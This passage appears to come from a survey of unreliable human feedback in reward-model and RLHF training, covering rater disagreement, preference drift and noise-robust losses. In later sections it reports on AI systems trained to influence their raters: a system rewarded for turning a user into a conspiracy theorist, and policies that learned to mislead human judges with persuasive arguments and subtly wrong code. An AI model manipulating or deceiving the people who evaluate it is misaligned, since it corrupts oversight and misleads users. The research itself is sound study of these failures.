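| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range brought jailbreak rates below the ordinary model's 25.1% only when combined with cautious scoring, which lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these models, so 13.4% is not the rate at which a finished chatbot would give harmful answers.

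Conflicts between people may be harder to detect than conflicts between two sets of instructions. When Zhang and colleagues tried the version with averages and standard deviations on MultiPref, it matched raters' choices 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary reward model. Their own version, which also learned from ties and the strength of each preference, matched 66.4%. It ranked a pair on which raters strongly diverged as more divisive than one on which they agreed 61.5% of the time, which is better than chance but misses many disagreements.

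Cautious scoring also has a drawback when raters disagree about values. It penalises any output that strongly divides them, which could include advice about the Pell Grant.

### How much average value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly a policy can serve people on average when their preferences differ. They assume that each rater gives every output a value between 0 and 1 and prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability σ(k · (u₁ − u₂)), where u₁ and u₂ are the outputs' values and k sets how closely choices follow those values. At k = 5, a rater chooses an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 about 99% of the time. Distortion is the best average value any policy could reach divided by the average value the trained policy reaches, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst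 case, people get half the average value they could have had.

If each rater gives one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible outputs, however many raters take part. This is 1.08 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 5.0 at k = 10.

An example with k = 5 shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 20% of raters value one special output at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special output at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special output wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50% of its comparisons, the same as every other output. Its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the comparisons don't show this difference.

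Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. Instead of using a single score, it looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. RLHF and DPO do worse. With no KL penalty, their distortion can be about k or higher when k is large, and it is at most the square of the formula's value, or 6.4 at k = 5.

The loss can be far larger when training limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Take three outputs D, E and F, again with k = 5. Suppose 97% of raters value D at 0.2, E at 0 and F at 1, and the other 3% value E at 1 and both D and F at 0. If nearly all comparisons are against F, E wins 3.6% of its comparisons and D wins 3.2%, so the reward model scores E above D. If the starting policy also almost never produces F, the limit keeps F rare, and training shifts probability from D, with an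 average value of 0.19, to E, with an average value of 0.03. At k = 10, the same construction can make D more than 600 times as valuable as the output that training favours.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that such extreme losses come from a mismatch between the outputs raters compare and those the starting policy produces. When the two match, RLHF with clipped rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by collecting comparisons of outputs from the policy they are about to train, rather than reusing comparisons of another model's.

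These figures describe the worst possible population, and nobody has shown that real raters come close to it. The calculation also assumes that one person's 0.2 means the same as another's, which comparisons can't confirm.

### Separate policies for groups and individuals

Developers could train a separate model for each group of raters instead of one policy for everyone. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate models on different groups' ratings and measured the models' toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on ratings from liberal participants improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative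 participants. The improvement was also 4.7 points larger with ratings from white participants than from Black participants, and 3.4 points larger with ratings from women than from men.

But people within a group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so a rater's gender, ethnicity or politics doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes. Part of that gain may come from the larger number of training examples, since each response had about three ratings.

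Groups can also share one policy that protects whichever of them does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use an algorithm that sorts the comparisons into groups and learns a reward model for each. They then train the policy to

maximise, over policies, the lowest average reward of any group

This rule would protect the students who need the Pell Grant, but it can also let a tiny group overrule everyone else. If an output gives 99% of people a gain of 1 unit and the other 1% a loss of 2, the policy should avoid it under this rule, even though the average gain is 0.97. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

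*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) helps the worst-off group in a different way. Its policy is given each user's group memberships and can give different users different outputs. The groups may overlap, and ten of them can produce 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. The algorithm therefore learns one policy that does nearly as well for every group as the best fixed mix of outputs for that group, up to the unavoidable distortion.

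In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the researchers simulated one comparison per person for training and measured value with ratings they had held back. The worst-off group received about 93% of the value of its best fixed mix (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (a distortion of 1.28). Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to chatbots.

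Personal models adapt the reward to each user. Few users give enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so most methods also learn from other users' comparisons. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a common design in which the reward combines shared factors, such as brevity or warmth, with weights that differ between users. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) presents a method that infers a compact description of each user and feeds it to the reward model. In tests on language datasets with diverse preferences, this method predicted choices more accurately than a single shared reward did. Halpern and colleagues note that a model fitted closely to one person may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce what they already believe, a risk that accuracy doesn't measure.

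All of these methods require records of which judgements came from the same person or group. If each rater makes only one anonymous comparison, a population that doesn't care between two outputs looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50% win rate. Having everyone judge the same pair twice can separate the two cases, because indifferent people would repeat their choice half the time, while people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the mix of preferences in a population.

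### Preferences that may not exist

Some raters may not have stable preferences that a personal model could learn. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether preferences are stable before deciding how to combine or personalise judgements. They cite a 1964 survey study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

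A personal model can mistake such judgments for a preference. Someone who doesn't care about length and judges five pairs of long and short answers has a 38% chance of choosing the same length at least four times. A model that treated those choices as a real preference would give this person consistently long or consistently short answers.

Consistent raters may disagree over what a word means rather than over values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would give the same answer if asked again, so a consistency test would not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, whereas a model fitted to each rater would preserve it.

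The objection is weaker when one response is clearly better than another, since Ghafouri and colleagues accept that most people probably have stable preferences in those cases. It matters most for unfamiliar moral and political questions, where developers also have the most reason to represent different views. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) addresses this by guiding users to reflect on what they want before a system learns from them. Users' answers may change after reflection, and a dataset that contains both the earlier and later answers needs a way to decide which to use.

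## Ratings that change over time

Whether a policy should learn a rater's earlier or later answer depends on why the answer changed. Raters' answers may improve as they learn the task or get worse as they tire of it. If developers rewrite the instructions or the population's preferences change, older answers that were right at the time become out of date. The policy can also change what raters see, expect or believe. In that case, the later answers are partly a product of the policy's training and can't serve as an independent check on it.

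Training a separate model for each person doesn't by itself solve the problem of changing preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants also treat preferences as fixed when they aim for what the user currently seems to want.

### Measuring drift

There is evidence of drift when raters contradict their earlier judgements more often as the time between judgements grows, or when their changes mostly go in the same direction. A changed answer alone is not enough, because inconsistent raters contradict themselves even when their views stay the same.

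Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs came up twice in every session. On these pairs, people changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

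The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the trend was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), so time explained little of the disagreement over two weeks. The more consistent half of the participants tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

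Unstable answers were also harder to predict. Neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the test answers were as inconsistent as the training answers. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable people also increased with the number of questions since training, so a model of these people goes out of date.

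Practice changed labels in a clearer direction. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark which of 20 social influence techniques appeared in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in one week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their original labels, and agreement between a person's two rounds, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44. The total number of labels hardly changed, but people used the vague category "liking" 25% less and the more specific "labeling" 46% more.

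These raters seem to have both learned and tired. They worked faster in the second round, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more competent, but they also reported more effort and frustration. The psychologists and communication experts began to list more consequences of each attempt at influence, while the parents, teachers and teenagers did not.

Language models learned slightly more from the later labels. With 30 dialogues as examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with second-round labels and 0.521 with first-round labels on a measure of overlap with people's labels for the other dialogues. This is weak evidence that the later labels were more accurate, because the same people produced the test labels after their first week, so the later labels and the test labels may reflect the same acquired habits. The researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the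 first round, so clearer instructions may account for some of the change.

Fatigue is a more likely explanation for the decline in agreement reported in Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues' *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana over about ten weeks. Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention. The table groups the tweets by the time between the first and last student's label.

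| Time between labels | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The time between two people's labels can't affect either label, so it must be a proxy for something else. The later batches had the longest gaps, the longest runs of one label and a clash with university deadlines. The table pools all the batches, so it doesn't separate these causes. Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that better scheduling would raise agreement on the same tweets, but they didn't test this. Even if agreement rose, the labels wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since people who work at the same time may misread a tweet in the same way.

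*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) covers much longer intervals, but with a single reader. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as exchange or negotiation. She did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between her passes, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Shvets had designed the categories herself, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. But the study included no repeat after a short interval, so the changes may reflect labels that were ambiguous from the start rather than drift in her judgment.

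None of these studies measured ratings used to train a deployed AI model. They show that judgements can change within weeks, but not how much drift commercial preference data contains. The repeated exchanges in PRISM measure inconsistency rather than drift. The idea that stress makes raters favour comforting responses remains untested.

### When standards rise

Absolute ratings change when raters become stricter or more lenient. Suppose a policy improves between spring and autumn, and its average score would rise from 0.60 to 0.65 if raters kept the same standards. In the same period, raters grow used to better systems and begin to mark everything 0.1 lower. The recorded average falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so the policy appears to have become worse.

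The stricter standard does no harm if training uses only the autumn ratings, but it can if a developer pools ratings from both periods. In the pooled data, the new policy's outputs score 0.05 lower than the old policy's, so a reward model fitted to that data may learn to penalise whatever distinguishes the new outputs from the old. Training on that reward pushes the policy back towards its earlier, worse behaviour.

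Standardising the ratings from each period separately removes the change in standards, but it also removes the improvement, because both averages become zero. Rating some of the spring outputs again in autumn would separate the two. Their average would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, which would show that standards rose by 0.1 and that the policy improved by 0.05.

If raters become stricter over time, comparisons made in one sitting are unaffected, because the stricter standard lowers both outputs' scores equally. A change in what raters care about can still reverse their preferences. Suppose one answer deserves 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, and another deserves 0.5 and 0.8. Raters who weigh the two qualities equally prefer the second answer, by 0.65 to 0.60. If accuracy later counts for 70% of their judgement, they prefer the first, by 0.72 to 0.59. Old comparisons of this pair then favour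 the answer that raters no longer prefer, even though those comparisons were correct when they were made.

### Praise that fades as behaviour improves

Raters also adjust their standards to the policy they are judging. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden ground. Workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog was bad (it crossed the forbidden ground), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the best path). In the third round, every dog took the detour.

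The first step of that third round was identical for everyone, yet workers gave it an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Fatigue can't explain this result, because all the workers had trained for the same number of rounds, though it could explain earlier researchers' observation that people praise a learner less as training goes on.

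MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles an advantage, which measures an action against the policy's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected long-run reward from following the policy from s. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0. If the policy chooses the good action 20% of the time, V is 0.2 and the action's advantage, Q − V, is 0.8. The advantage falls to 0.1 when the policy chooses the good action 90% of the time, and to zero at 100%. A rater whose praise tracks the advantage will therefore praise the same action less as the policy improves.

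The virtual-dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but its results only roughly fit the claim that feedback equals the advantage. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of zero for taking it again, yet workers gave that step the lowest average rating, perhaps because they were annoyed that their earlier feedback had changed nothing.

A learner that treats each rating as an estimate of a fixed reward can abandon good behaviour when praise fades. TAMER, an earlier method, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose repeated praise has taught it to predict 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. The trainer, now satisfied, gives a single reward of 1 for staying still. This lowers the prediction for staying still towards 1, and once it drops below 2, the learner moves forward.

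MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They trained it to stay by giving many rapid rewards, then trained it to move forward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for staying, it drove forward.

Their own algorithm, COACH, puts the trainer's feedback f where the policy gradient normally has the advantage:

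update direction = average of f · ∇log π(a | s)

Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and weaker praise only makes the increase smaller. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did the training, and the team built the ball-and-cylinder test to expose TAMER's weakness, so the results don't show how often the failure happens in practice, although the reason for it is clear from the two update rules.

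Reusing old feedback brings back part of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks, which learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. This version stores past feedback and trains on it again to learn more from each rating. It corrects for changes in how likely the policy is to take each action, but the stored feedback still reflects what the trainer expected of an earlier policy.

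The reasoning about TAMER also applies to a reward model trained on ratings of several versions of a policy. Raters may have praised a mediocre answer when the policy was poor and criticized it once the policy was good, and the reward model learns an average of the two ratings. Comparisons are safer because raters judge two outputs against each other instead of against what they have come to expect.

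### Giving recent comparisons more weight

If people's preferences have really changed, a developer can make old comparisons count for less. Son and colleagues do this with NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO). They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on time:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ at time t) = σ(r(y₁, t) − r(y₂, t))

A dataset rarely has enough comparisons to learn a separate reward for every date. NS-DPO therefore learns only the reward at the present time T, and multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by

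γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest comparison has a weight of 1, and each earlier step multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half of its weight about every 13.5 steps. Son and colleagues apply these weights to the usual DPO loss, so the policy still learns without a separate reward model. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The only extra information it needs is the date of each comparison.

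Choosing γ involves a trade-off. Suppose a dataset has one comparison of the same two kinds of output at each of 100 steps, and everyone's preference reverses after step 66. With equal weights, the policy learns the old view because 66% of the data supports it. Discounting older comparisons shifts weight to the new view but leaves less data to average. The last column below gives the number of equally weighted labels that would have the same random error, calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

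| Discount γ | Weight on the new view | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 34% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 46% | 92 |
| 0.98 | 57% | 76 |
| 0.95 | 83% | 39 |
| 0.90 | 97% | 19 |

With γ = 0.95, 83% of the weight is on the new view, but the effective size of the dataset is only about 39 labels. The remaining 17% acts like a flip rate and shrinks the new view's lead to 66% of its full size. For a close pair, this leaves about as much information as 17 clean labels (39 × 0.66²). A developer who knew when the change happened could discard all earlier labels and keep the 34 collected since. But that would also discard old comparisons on subjects where nobody had changed their mind, while discounting keeps them at a lower weight.

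Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on simulated drift, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured how often the trained policy's implied reward favoured the right answer in new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. In one test, they gradually changed the preferred answers to survey questions from those common in the United States to those common in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO stayed above 60%, while ordinary DPO scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change, did not meaningfully help.

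In another test, one reward model labelled the comparisons before step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one labelled the rest. The researchers varied how often the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100% of comparisons. When disagreement was high and the change was recent, NS-DPO's lead over methods without discounting reached 20 percentage points. When the models disagreed on 70% or less, the two approaches did equally well. The share of outdated labels helps explain this. With a change at step 66 and 70% disagreement, about 46% of all labels are out of date, so a narrow majority still match the second model.

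In a third test, which resembles a change of instructions, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either suddenly or gradually. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 percentage points when the change was gradual. But the researchers set γ for this dataset with a formula that included the date of the change. With real data, a developer would have to estimate that date or choose γ by testing on recent comparisons. In a small artificial problem, final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, so γ may not need to be exact.

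For a simple class of policies, they also prove that when preferences drift, the gap in reward between the learned policy and the best one shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. With fixed rewards, the standard bound on this gap shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons under drift, but only 4 times as many without it. The proof assumes a known limit on how much preferences change in total and uses that limit to set γ.

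Discounting older judgements helps only if the newest ones are the ones worth learning. This is true after a real change in preferences, and perhaps when annotators improve with practice. But in the Setswana study, discounting would have given the most weight to the batches on which the students agreed least. Keswani and colleagues similarly argue that reweighting suits legitimate changes, while random instability requires methods that tolerate noise.

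### Systems that change what people want

Discounting treats drift as external to the system. If the system can cause drift, training may reward the system for making people easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which each action can change both the world and the person who judges it.

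In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he dislikes them, and seeing one has a value of −100 to him. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each one a value of 100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0, and the system is rewarded by Bob's opinion at each moment. Showing him conspiracy theories for H steps then earns

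−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

With a horizon of more than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob. The table shows how this objective and four others apply to him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if the horizon is longer than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
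| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even with a horizon of one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | Would keep someone who starts as a conspiracy theorist that way |
| Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Can favour clickbait, which pleases now and costs trust later |
| Every possible Bob's, all of whom must do at least as well as with no action | Leave him alone | Can rule out everything except doing nothing |

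Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either encourages undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. We can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. A language course that someone hates at first and later loves could have exactly the same numerical values as Bob's conversion, and most people would think the course did some good.

They argue that standard RLHF for language models is close to the objective that uses Bob's judgement at the end, because raters choose between responses after reading them. A response can earn a high rating by changing what the rater believes, through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving something out. Reading one response is more likely to change a rater's beliefs about a fact than their values. Users who talk to a system for months and rate its answers have far more opportunity to change.

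*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences appear only afterwards, and results from the shopping assistants that learned from customers' hindsight support this. But a later judgement may also reflect the system's influence, which complicates the case for waiting. Hindsight is safer to rely on when it concerns a fact, such as whether a television has the promised resolution, than when the system has had time to change what the person values.

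*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2026 paper by Kanwal and Tran, who argue that alignment should mean regulating how AI systems affect the development of human preferences. This changes the goal of alignment, but someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable.

### Raters misled by the trained policy

Training a model can also make its raters less accurate without changing what they want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a long story, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct, usually within 3 to 10 minutes. After RLHF, people's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programs.

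The trained policy wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests people devised. Its code was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. On the story questions, it learned to support its answers with selected evidence and persuasive arguments.

Training that makes raters accept more wrong answers can look like progress. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and raters accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 64%, approval rises to 72%, though half of the answers are still wrong. The raters' error rate measured before training would no longer apply, even if the raters themselves had not changed.

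Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they presented in 2026. They found that the training code had cut each story to its first 482 tokens (short pieces of text). By GPT-4o's assessment, about 87% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, which left persuasive argument as the main thing to reward.

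The researchers first reproduced the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy did not. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The policy therefore failed to learn the task because text was missing, but the older model or the prompts must also have contributed to the original decline in accuracy.

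The critique covers only one of the original settings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming policy, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. They also say training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and they stand by their conclusion.

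The original study still shows that people can become worse at judging a policy after it has been trained, at least when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from merely convincing ones. The size of the effect may not generalise to systems trained with better information. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. Their results suggest the incentive weakens when the reward model can check an answer against its source, because telling the truth then becomes an easier way to score highly.

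## Methods for training on unreliable labels

A comparison dataset records what raters chose but not whether they were right. Any method that corrects for bad labels therefore needs extra information or assumptions, such as a known error rate, an assumption about how errors are distributed, several labels per item, or a small set of trusted labels. For example, giving less weight to old comparisons requires their dates and an assumption that newer ones are better.

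### A known flip rate

Suppose random flips reverse a share ε of the labels and the trainer knows ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss for each comparison with

[(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(recorded) is the ordinary DPO loss for the label on record, and L(reversed) is the loss for the opposite label. The researchers call this method robust DPO, or rDPO. Let L be the loss with the true label and L′ the loss with the wrong one. The record is right with probability 1 − ε, so the corrected loss averages

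[(1 − ε) · ((1 − ε)L − εL′) + ε · ((1 − ε)L′ − εL)] / (1 − 2ε)

The L′ terms cancel, and the coefficient of L is ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε) = 1, so the average equals the clean loss. Noise-corrected GRPO applies the same idea to rewards.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

(1 − ε) · L(recorded) + ε · L(reversed)

cDPO is a form of label smoothing. With ε = 0.2, it trains the policy as if each recorded winner should win only 80% of the time. Averaged over random label flips, its loss differs from the loss on clean labels in a way that adds to the effect of the flips instead of correcting it. If raters prefer one output to another 80% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the learned reward gap under plain DPO from 1.39 to 0.75. cDPO shrinks the gap further, to 0.44, while rDPO restores it to 1.39.

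cDPO may still be better at preventing memorisation. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare the methods by how strongly each label affects the update. In plain DPO, this weight is 1 − p, where p is the chance of winning that the policy implies for the recorded winner. cDPO subtracts ε, so a label stops pulling once p reaches 1 − ε. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.2 the weight never falls below 0.33. Opposing labels should balance that pull, but most datasets have only one label per pair, so a large network could keep widening the gap.

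rDPO also can't recover the information that flips destroy. For a simple class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Flips multiply that bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), so at a 20% flip rate the same guarantee takes about 2.8 times as many labels. Since developers rarely know the flip rate, the researchers suggest choosing ε by testing on held-out data.

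Neither method can detect an error that favours one kind of output. Suppose 60% of raters pick the worse of two outputs because it is longer. With ε = 0.2, rDPO adjusts that share to 67%, which increases the worse output's lead in log-odds from 0.41 to 0.69.

### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses give the right ranking without a known flip rate. Let z be the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). With random flips, its average is

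(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK

Randomly flipping labels at a rate ε below one half only rescales the expected sigmoid loss and adds a constant, so the minimum stays in the same place. The sigmoid loss gives each label a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability the policy implies for the recorded winner. If p is 2%, the label has a weight of 0.98 in DPO but only about 0.02 with the sigmoid loss. Labels that strongly contradict what the policy has already learned therefore have little effect on training with the sigmoid loss.

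However, symmetric losses don't recover the size of a preference. If 51% of labels favour one output, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' scores grows, just as it would if every label favoured that output. Training stops before the gap becomes infinite, but the loss still pushes the policy towards the majority's choice. This can turn a near-even split in raters' tastes into a one-sided policy and amplify a small bias that raters share.

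*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* extends the guarantee to flip rates that depend on whether the first or second response was better, provided both rates are below one half. The paper's example of such an error is a rater who always favours GPT-4's outputs over GPT-3.5's. This example breaks the condition, because the rater's label is always wrong when GPT-3.5's output is better.

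The same paper compared several methods in its experiment with flipped labels, including ROPO (robust preference optimisation), which mixes DPO's loss with the sigmoid loss. Full ROPO also filters labels and generates new responses, but the experiment used only its loss. The table gives win rates against a reference response.

| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
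|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO (loss only) | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

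The sigmoid loss had the largest gain over plain DPO, 5.8 points on UltraFeedback at a 30% flip rate. rDPO did no better than DPO, although it received the exact rate of added flips. The single pass through the data may have left the policy too far from any loss's minimum for the correction to matter. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, found rDPO more robust than both DPO and cDPO.

The sigmoid loss already led DPO by 3 points on UltraFeedback with no flipped labels, so much of its 5.2-point lead with 40% of labels flipped may not come from resistance to the added errors. The significance tests also accounted only for variation across repeated sampling of responses, not across repeated training runs.

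Symmetric losses helped much more in the handwritten-digit test, where the network trained on the same labels a hundred times. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 82.2% with the ramp loss, which is symmetric, and 66.2% with the standard loss. This suggests that symmetric losses help most when repeated training would otherwise lead a network to memorise the wrong labels.

### Errors that depend on the item

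People make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip probability for each one, using the responses' lengths, how probable the policy finds their text and the rewards it implies. For each of these, they use the average over the two responses and the size of the difference. The loss is

−log[(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)]

which is the negative log of the recorded label's probability after a possible flip. Training first fits the flip model, using what the policy learned early on, then alternates between updating the policy and the flip model. At ε = 0.2, a label with p = 0.05 has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above that the policy learns from the reversed label.

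The policy and the flip model learn from the same labels, which makes it difficult to separate raters' preferences from flipped labels. If an output wins 68% of its comparisons, raters may prefer it 80% of the time with 20% of labels flipped, or 68% of the time with none flipped. Only the flip model's restricted form separates these explanations. Its features also stay the same when the two responses swap places, so it can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ, but not that raters favour the longer response.

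Another approach looks for labels that clash with those of similar responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, train a reward model on labels that mark single responses as good or bad. Matching the label of response i to the reward model's prediction for response j has a cost of

squared distance between i and j + loss between label i and prediction j

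Optimal transport matches labels to predictions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, with distances calculated from a fixed language model's numerical representations of the text. To allow for errors, the method matches only part of the data, such as 80% if the trainer expects 20% of labels to be wrong. It leaves out the labels that would add the most distance, and the reward model learns from the rest.

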